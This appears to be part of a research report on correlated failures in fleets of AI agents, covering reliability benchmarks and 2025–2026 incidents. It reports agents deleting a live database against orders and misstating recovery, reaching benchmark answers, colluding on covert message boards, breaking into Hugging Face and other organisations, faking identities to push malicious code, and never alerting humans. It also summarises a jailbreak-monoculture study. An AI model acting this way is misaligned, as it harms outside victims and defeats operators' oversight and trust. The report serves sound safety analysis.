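The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after another team found errors in the other 24, and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. They ran each task five times, reworded each request five ways and made about 20 percent of tool calls fail. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

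Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, averaged across both benchmarks. Overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. The table also lists the most accurate agent's scores.

| Metric | Lowest of 15 | Highest of 15 | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Trajectory consistency, mix | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
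| Trajectory consistency, order | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

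Rewording a request generally reduced accuracy more than tool failures did. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when the wording changed. Calibration has improved in recent models, but the most accurate agent was barely better than chance at assigning higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

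The paper concludes that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, mostly on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3 percent and a reliability of 0.81, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5 percent and 0.89. The reliability gain looks small as a difference of 0.08, but it closed about 40 percent of the gap to a perfect 1, while the error rate fell by about half. GAIA fits the paper's conclusion better, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives its reliability on GAIA as 0.79.

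Some of the scores changed after the team corrected its methods. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all its runs ended the same way. The team's announcement of the preprint, *New Paper*, reported scores from 0.30 to 0.75, while the final range is 0.55 to 0.87, partly because of the new formula. Agent A's true score is 0.64, but with five runs per task, its estimated score would average 0.59 under the old formula and 0.71 under the new one. The new formula overestimates the score because a few runs often agree by chance.

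The team also found three ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers: a file containing the answer in the agent's own directory, a file path that revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers online. It took steps against all three before publishing the final results. The remaining limits include the small number of tasks, the use of only one scaffold per benchmark, and the use of a language model to judge safety.

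### How consistency depends on correlation

The definition of outcome consistency implies a relationship with correlated failure, though the paper doesn't connect the two. Let a be the agent's accuracy and c the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task.

1. For one task, (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Outcome consistency is therefore 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p).
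2. The average of p(1 − p) is a(1 − a) − Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the success rate between tasks.
3. By the same reasoning as for risk that varies from day to day, c = Var(p) / [a(1 − a)]. The average of p(1 − p) is therefore a(1 − a)(1 − c).

Putting these together gives

Outcome consistency = 1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − c).

Agent A has a c of 0 and a score of 1 − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.64, while agent B has a c of 1 and a score of 1. At any given accuracy, consistency rises with correlation, so the agent whose copies fail on the same tasks gets the higher score.

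Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although the paper's metrics are meant to be independent of it. An agent whose runs are uncorrelated scores 0.04 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.81 at 95 percent. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 has higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.2 (0.83 versus 0.80) because it is more accurate. The formula implies a lower correlation between its runs, about 0.74 versus 0.79, though allowing for the small number of runs would lower both correlations. With only 26 tasks, a change in one task's results could account for the whole gap in consistency.

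Inaccurate agents can also score well on consistency. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent solved 12.9 percent of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, tied for the highest of the 15 agents, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time.

When failures are rare, the score gives almost no information about correlation. The example fleet fails on one action in a million, so its outcome consistency would be at least 0.999996 even if its copies failed independently, and 1 if they always failed together. Its pass^8 would be between 99.9992 and 99.9999 percent. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't measure differences this small.

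The measured correlations may also be higher than those in a working fleet. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors in the computation. They warn that agents may be less consistent when operators leave sampling on.

### The case for predictable failures

The paper has good reason to prefer agent B, because at the same accuracy, an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to debug and to use safely than one that fails unpredictably. If an operator ran every kind of task twice, agent B would fail the same ones both times, and the operator could give those to people and leave the rest to the agent. Agent A has no such fixed set, so a person would have to check all its work.

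Agent A benefits from repetition. If a checker can recognise and undo a failed attempt, allowing three attempts cuts the failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. Taking a majority vote of three copies cuts it to about 1 in 36. Neither method helps agent B, which fails the same way every time.

The case for agent B is strongest when the same kinds of task recur and failures are common enough to appear in testing. It is weaker for the rare conditions that cause mass failures, because a test of ordinary size will probably miss them and the operator won't know which tasks to keep away from the agent. The agent's stated confidence might not help identify those tasks either, given the low discrimination scores above.

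### What a fleet-level report would need

The two agents differ most when many copies receive the same task. Suppose 10,000 copies all receive the same randomly chosen task each day, and each failure costs $3,000.

| | Fleet of agent A | Fleet of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 30 | 3,000 |
| Days when every copy fails | effectively never | 1 in 10 |
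| Typical loss on the worst of 100 days | $3.2 million | $30 million |

If each copy received its own random task instead, both fleets would look like the fleet of agent A. An operator therefore needs figures that describe the fleet and its inputs as well as the agent:

- **Failures per day**, with the variance of the daily count, since a variance far above the average suggests a shared cause.
- **Failures per group of inputs**, such as a supplier, a file type or a software version. Thirty failures in a month mean something different if they all involve one supplier's invoices.
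- **The all-fail rate**, measured by giving many copies the same inputs, and the share of inputs on which, for example, more than a tenth of copies fail.
- **The worst-day loss**, together with the number of days on record.

Existing benchmarks could supply some of this information. Anyone who runs each task five times can count the tasks the agent fails every time. The Princeton tracker charts the outcome consistency of each task, which is 1 whether the agent always solves the task or always fails it. The paper also recommends repeating benchmarks at regular intervals as software and data change, which would help show whether results vary by date.

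Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and documented evidence. A change to the model, the prompt or a tool may invalidate that evidence. They recommend reporting success on all of k tries and publishing registries of how many systems are in use and for how many task-hours or tool calls, figures that incident reports usually leave out. They note that failures in field records can depend on one another and that their counts can vary more than those of independent failures would, so an operator can't assume the simple Poisson model applies.

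There is no clear sign that any developer published a full set of fleet-level figures in 2025 or 2026, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites none. Companies may calculate them privately from their own logs. The closest published example may be OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour in GPT-5 models, described earlier. Its rates are averages, so they can't show whether the cases were spread over weeks or happened in one afternoon, or how many came from the same kind of request.

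## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish figures for whole fleets of agents, so most evidence about how deployed agents fail comes from case reports. Few of these reports include all four facts needed to show whether failures were correlated: how many agents were running, how many misbehaved, over what period, and whether the agents could influence one another.

### Scattered failures

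In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on social media that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

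As far as is known, one agent misbehaved in one project, and no other agent influenced it. But Replit made the change for all its customers, which suggests that other copies could have made the same mistake. There seem to be no public figures for how many did or how many copies were running, so we can't calculate a failure rate from this case.

There is a much better count of Anthropic's breaches. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review found six runs, in three incidents, in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500. Many of the other runs probably never had a working connection, so the rate among connected runs is likely higher.

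These breaches were more like mistakes than defiance. Anthropic says testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Claude thought the systems it found were part of the exercise. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that each incident involved a different model in a different hacking exercise, and that the earliest dates from April. The three incidents therefore look separate. But they involved six runs in total, so at least one incident included more than one run, and copies given the same faulty set-up probably made the same mistake.

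The third case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran cyber challenges 122 times and found that in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, an agent invented online identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the activity took place on 25–28 July, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

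If the 19 actions had been spread at random across the 122 runs, they would have occurred in about 18 different runs, not ten. An agent that had misbehaved once tended to do so again, so it is better to count runs than actions. Misbehaviour also depended heavily on the model. TechSpot reports that the tests covered seven models. If AISI had divided the runs evenly among them, Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in about half of its runs, and five models in none. The split may have been uneven, and according to the security group Red Sky Alliance, AISI treats its figure as a count, not a rate.

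The ten runs may not have been independent either. Each agent was supposed to be solving its own challenge, but Anderson points out that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case also began as a test. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist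 of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them searched for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

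Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, and submitting them would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they believed a grader would also check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI did not use, and this one false belief led to the attack. On 11 July an agent found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the group hoped to find clues about the grader. About 700 agents joined in. They reached production systems and downloaded private data.

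Only a small share of the whole fleet misbehaved in this way. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, so no more than 6 percent used the board and no more than 3.5 percent attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt some kind of cheating in 12.6 percent of test runs, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Breaking into another company is far worse than most cheating. The low average rate also does not show that the 700 attackers all chose the same target within about a day. Of 533 agents that were on the board at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

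None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it, and one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Their shared situation may be part of the reason, since some that considered a warning saw no way to send one, but whatever the cause, a thousand extra copies did not make the operator any more likely to be warned.

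| Case | Agents or runs | Misbehaved | Period | Could they influence one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No public figure | 1 known | One project, July 2025 | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's tests | 141,006 runs | 6 runs | April to July 2026 | Unlikely between the three incidents |
| AISI's tests | 122 runs | 10 runs | 25–28 July 2026 | Yes, through public repositories |
| Hugging Face | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | 8–13 July 2026 | Yes, constantly |

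### Shared weaknesses or spread

The Hugging Face case is Anderson's main evidence that copies tend to misbehave together. If he is right, a safety argument that rests only on models having no lasting hidden goals would not cover this danger, because these agents were mostly trying to pass a test. He published on the same day as OpenAI's report and the independent report, and called his claims somewhat speculative because investigations were still under way.

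The agents talked to one another, however, which makes it harder to tell why they misbehaved together. They may have done so because they had the same weights and the same impossible tasks, in which case they would have done much the same in isolation. Or a few may have misbehaved first and led the others to do the same. Cutting the connections between copies would prevent only this spread.

There is good evidence that the agents shared a weakness, because they repeatedly built message boards. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs were leaving notes for one another in May, and agents in an ExploitGym test did so again in June and early July. OpenAI then replaced the software store, which erased the messages. On 8 July agents started two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded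 agents for improvising ways to communicate and for probing systems that were off limits. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on one internal research model, which had trained while an earlier board was in use, so the habit may have been in the weights that all its copies shared.

The tasks were also a common cause. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. But having an unsolved task was not enough by itself to lead an agent to the board. If OpenAI spread at least 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 of them had an unsolved one, and at most about 27 percent of those could have been on the board.

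There is equally direct evidence that participation spread from agent to agent. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent within hours of one agent showing that a way in worked. Agents shared stolen credentials and working tools, which let others do things they might not have managed alone. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents gave up their own tasks for the group. One agreed, after others urged it, to end its run early so that they could learn how the grader worked, although it still had a very large computing budget.

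Contact with each other also occasionally restrained the agents. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

One agent gave both explanations in one line of its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 25 as directly assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the group. These labels suggest that most joined because the attack seemed useful for a problem they shared, but the agents learned of it from the board. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely.

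Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on it were therefore a selected group, probably more easily persuaded than an average copy, so their 90 percent participation rate can't be applied to the rest of the fleet.

### Logs that could separate the two

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied can't settle the matter, because OpenAI picked them out by searching for use of the board or signs of the intrusion. They capture a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board, but they include almost no agents that never saw it. Separating a shared weakness from spread would take records of a different kind:

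- **A random sample of all the agents launched**, including those that never found the board. This would show how often isolated copies broke the rules.
- **The time at which each agent first read the board and first broke the rules.** OpenAI's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions happened.
- **Each agent's model, task and computing budget**, so that an analyst can compare like with like. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the board, according to OpenAI.
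- **Everything that passed between sessions**, including leftover files. On 19 July, copies of a different internal model regained control of OpenAI's software store with material that earlier agents had left there.

Among agents trying to cheat, the most useful comparison would be between those that had found the board and those that had not. If 90 percent of the first group had attacked an outside company, and 5 percent of the second had done so on their own, finding the board would have made an attack 18 times as likely. If instead 80 percent of the second group had attacked, finding the board would have added little, and copies in separate sealed environments would have failed almost as badly.

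Researchers could answer the question more clearly by running copies of the same model on the same tasks, some with a shared channel and some without. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the model that led the attack because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the attackers were copies of the same model. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The same problem arises when copies of an agent check one another.

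### Tests with safeguards reduced

Three of the four cases happened in cybersecurity tests, where the developers or testers had switched off some protections to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says its models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. The agents in AISI's tests were deliberately given internet access. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it, and AISI names this as a possible contributing cause.

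OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. OpenAI also found that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

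These are good reasons not to apply the figures to ordinary office agents. But the results are OpenAI's own, and the independent investigators didn't assess its safeguards. A 100-fold cut in how often one agent misbehaves is also little help in predicting what happens after one does. If that agent posts a working method where 10,000 others can read it, how many of them also misbehave depends on how readily they copy the method.

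Some of the conditions in these incidents also occur in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Agents at work also encounter broken tools, missing files and requests that nobody could fulfil, and copies in one company often share storage. A supplier's outage may put thousands of an operator's agents in that position at the same moment. Replit's agent was an ordinary product with a paying customer when it deleted the database.

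### Reporting bias

Public cases are a poor sample of all failures because a single error rarely becomes news. An agent may overwrite a file that someone then restores, and nobody outside the company hears about it. The incident with Lemkin's database became widely known because he wrote about it to a large audience. An attack by 700 agents on a well-known company, however, draws investigators, police reports and headlines.

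Public records can greatly overstate the share of failures that are clustered. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 isolated failures over some years and one mass failure of 10,000 copies. If one in 1,000 isolated failures becomes public and the mass failure does too, the public record contains ten isolated failures and 10,000 clustered ones. Counting failed copies in that record would suggest that 99.9 percent of failures were clustered, when the true share is half. Counting events would suggest that one in 11 was a mass failure, when the true share is one in 10,001.

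The timing of disclosures can also make separate events look like a cluster. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations disclosed further cases on 4 August. The announcements came within three weeks, but the events went back to April. Incident databases can also obscure the number and timing of events. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, is dated 1 September and covers all three Anthropic breaches, so an analyst who counted entries by date would record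 one incident in September instead of three between April and July.

The bias can also hide clusters. If a faulty update makes 50 customers' agents each lose one file, the customers may never learn of each other's losses, and each complaint will look like an isolated accident. Victims can also miss a breach altogether. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed.

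Even 700 agents acting together can escape their operator's attention. A monitoring alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to a message board the agents had improvised, but the staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after the victim made it public.

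Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs avoids much of this bias because it searched a defined set of records whether or not anyone had complained, but it covered only tests in which a model might have reached the internet. An operator could do the same for ordinary work by sampling sessions at random each month, recording every serious error, and noting which errors occurred at the same time or after the same change. The record would then include isolated failures as well as clusters.

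## Causes of shared failure other than the weights

When copies of an agent fail together, the cause may be their shared weights. But each copy also depends on its operator's instructions, the servers that run the model, the data centre that houses them, the tools it uses and any filter that checks its actions. Thousands of copies can share each of these, and so can agents built on rival companies' models. Switching to a different model removes some of these shared dependencies but not others.

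### A model update

When an update is faulty, the flaw is in the new weights, but all users encounter it at once because one company replaces the weights for everyone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and that OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings.

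ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Probably fewer people than that encountered the sycophancy, since many would have asked nothing that weekend that invited flattery. The harm from the chatbot was mostly bad advice. An agent with the same tendency might carry out a customer's rash instruction instead of questioning it, and every copy would acquire the tendency at the same time.

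Simon Willison notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a commentary on OpenAI's report, that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Each update is one trial, however many people use it. One withdrawal in five or six trials is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1 percent to more than half.

A different model would have removed this link, and so did going back to the old one.

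### The operator's instructions

Most operators put a standing set of instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI apologized and blamed an update to the software that feeds Grok its input. For about 16 hours, outdated instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

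The instructions may have played a part in the GPT-4o case too. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompt before and after the withdrawal, and to have found changes that could explain the flattery. The claim comes from outside OpenAI, and text extracted this way may not match the real prompt. OpenAI did say it would change its system prompts as well as its training.

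Changing the model might weaken the link between shared instructions and shared failure but wouldn't reliably remove it. A new model may react differently to the same instructions, but if an operator tells agents not to bother customers with confirmation requests, even a careful new model will skip them.

### The servers

Identical weights can give worse answers on badly configured servers, as happened with Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the first of three bugs to 5 August, when a routing error began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August the company changed how it spread traffic between servers, and the routing error began to affect many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet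 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025).

Anthropic reports that many users had problems while others saw normal performance, which suggests that the router misdirected the same users' requests repeatedly. If it had misdirected requests at random in that hour, anyone who sent 20 would have had a 97 percent chance of at least one being misdirected.

Another bug corrupted the output of three models with different weights. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. An operator who moved a fleet from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 on 26 August would have hit the same bug. The remaining bug, in software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

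On Google Cloud, where customers can also use Claude, the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests between 27 August and 16 September. That figure is a three-week average rather than a worst-hour rate, but the weights can hardly explain such a large gap.

Anthropic had trouble finding these faults because each produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so users' complaints pointed to no single cause.

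A company's internal systems can also take down all its products together. In December 2024 OpenAI's programming interface, ChatGPT and the video generator Sora failed for about four hours, and moving to another OpenAI model would not have helped. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, OpenAI had installed a new service to collect measurements from its computers, and its settings made every machine run a demanding operation at the same time. Each operation took more computation in a larger cluster, so most of the large clusters stopped working properly, while a trial on a small one would have shown little.

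### A data centre that rivals share

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half of each other. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's at 6:30. OpenAI's problems began at around 7:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed an outage.

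Outages of Grok and Claude may have had a common cause. Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to unnamed "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of those partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in a directory of data centres, describes a Memphis site whose chips belong to SpaceXAI and whose entire capacity Anthropic agreed to use in May 2026.

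Anthropic attributed its errors only to an "infrastructure issue" and didn't name a supplier. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 under the agreement, Grok must run on other machines, so a fault that affected both companies would have to be in something the machines share, such as power or networking. But the companies may have divided the capacity differently by September. The link is plausible, but neither company has confirmed it.

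The case for including ChatGPT is weaker. OpenAI blamed a routing error and fixed it at around 8:17 a.m., though ChatGPT had more errors later. Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and the network company Cloudflare reported no major incidents that would have affected everyone. ITPro mentions another theory, popular among users on X, that people who had lost access to Grok and Claude switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. In that case the failure would have spread from one company to the next without any shared equipment. OpenAI's routing error doesn't obviously fit this theory, but a surge in traffic can expose a fault that doesn't appear when traffic is low.

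The coding tool Cursor, which runs on several companies' models, also went down. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. An operator who had divided a fleet between those two models would have lost both halves that morning. Using a different model prevents this kind of shared failure only if that model runs in a different place, and customers often don't know where a model runs.

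### Tools and filters

Agents use tools such as email, calendars and payment systems through connectors, the software that joins an agent to each tool. Agents built on different models can depend on the same connector. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day on 12 and 13 November 2026, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. The failure reached 74 countries and territories and also affected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). An agent that read its instructions from an Outlook inbox would have stopped receiving them, whichever company had trained its model.

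A tool that returns wrong data could do more damage than one that stops working. When a tool stops working, many agents will wait, although some may start probing their surroundings, as OpenAI's did. But if a payment connector reported prices in cents where agents expected euros, every copy would pay 100 times too much, and a better model would help only if it detected that the amounts were odd.

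Operators also share safety filters, programs that check an agent's requests or actions and block the dangerous ones. A filter can make a fleet look much safer than its agents are. Suppose the example fleet's copies attempt 100 serious mistakes a day and a filter stops 99 of them, which leaves the usual one failure a day. If a bad update disables the filter for a day, all 100 mistakes get through. If this happens one day in 1,000, the average number of failures per day rises by only about a tenth.

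The jump is larger for better filters. With a filter that stops 999 mistakes in 1,000, the same single failure a day could come from 1,000 attempts. An operator has to count blocked attempts as well as failures to tell how much depends on the filter. The factor of 100 is plausible, since the commercial set-up that OpenAI tested after the Hugging Face attack cut break-ins by at least that much.

Changing the agent's model does not change the filter. The change may still help if the filter is also a language model, because similar models tend to overlook the same mistakes.

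### Weaknesses inherited from a teacher

Models from different companies can inherit a weakness from the same source through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, note that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into models from the Qwen and Llama families. Versions of open models from five developers have also been trained on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5.

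They measured how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. An attack here is a text crafted to make a model comply with a harmful request. Eight models with entirely separate weaknesses need eight attacks, and eight with one weakness in common need only one. The search works as follows:

1. Look for a single attack that breaks as many of the models as possible.
2. Set aside the models it broke.
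3. Repeat with the rest until none remain.

This gives an upper limit, since a better search might need fewer attacks. The experiment used 100 harmful requests and tested the original models, then the same models after all of them were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and then after further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break the whole group.

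| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five providers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

The groups lost protection at different stages. DeepSeek-R1's answers caused most of the loss in the more varied group, and Claude's caused most of it in the other, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

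Testing each model separately would have missed much of the change. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the group fell by 15.0 percent, while the models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by only 5.3 percent.

Some of the decline may come from further training itself, which can weaken a model's safety habits whatever the source of the text, rather than from the shared teacher. The study would include this weakening in its results because it counts a model as broken if it complies with the plain request, even without an attack. Comparing these students with ones that each learned from a different teacher would better isolate the effect of sharing a teacher. The attacks were also deliberate, so the results don't show whether students share a teacher's accidental mistakes to the same extent.

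Switching to a different model removes this link only if the two models have no teacher in common, which can be hard to find out. The models from Google and Writer that shared nearly all their wrong answers had no publicly known connection.

### Which links a different model removes

| What the copies share | Documented case | Who or what it affected | Does a different model remove the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
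| Model update | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Up to 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Yes |
| Operator's instructions | Grok, July 2025 | Grok's replies on X, for about 16 hours | Not reliably, if the instructions stay the same |
| Servers | Claude, August to September 2025 | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | Only if it runs on other servers |
| Provider's internal systems | OpenAI, December 2024 | ChatGPT, Sora and the programming interface | Only if it comes from another provider |
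| Data centre | Memphis, September 2026 | Grok, and possibly Claude | Only if it runs elsewhere |
| Tools and connectors | Microsoft email, November 2026 | 450 million users | No |
| Safety filter | Invented example above | Every copy behind the filter | No |
| Teacher model | Distillation study, 2026 | Groups of six and eight models | Only if it has a different teacher |

### Clusters without a common cause

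Several failures in a short time can also be a coincidence. Microsoft's email failure was one of four prominent outages in five days. On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide after a router problem, and on 16 November systems failed at the bank JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. Many people online suspected AI agents or hackers. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that experts saw no sign of hacking and thought the outages were probably unconnected. The organisations gave separate explanations, including a months-old bug at Microsoft and a flood of traffic through old equipment at the FAA.

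The Poisson distribution shows how often unrelated outages would bunch like this. Suppose there are 50 major outages a year at random times, or 0.96 a week. The chance of four or more in a given week is

1 − e^(−0.96) × (1 + 0.96 + 0.96²/2 + 0.96³/6) ≈ 1.7 percent.

Over 52 weeks that comes to 0.87, so about one week a year has four or more unrelated major outages. If the seven days can start on any day, not just Monday, such clusters occur about twice a year.

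Fifty major outages a year is a reasonable figure. The outage-tracking site Downdetector typically counts five in 30 days, or about 60 a year. It counted only three in the 30 days that included the November cluster, even though the week ending 16 November had nearly 6 million US problem reports, the highest weekly total in a year. Every year has a highest week, and this one stood out because the failures affected very large services.

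These figures don't exclude a weaker connection, in which hurried security patching raises the outage rate everywhere without any one outage causing another. This would resemble the varying daily risk in the mixture models described earlier. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that companies were patching security holes "on much larger scale" than before, and AI models have recently found thousands of such holes. If the outage rate doubled to 100 a year, weeks with four or more outages would become nearly eight times as common, at between six and seven a year. One such week is therefore some evidence of a higher rate, but Downdetector's low monthly count is evidence against it.

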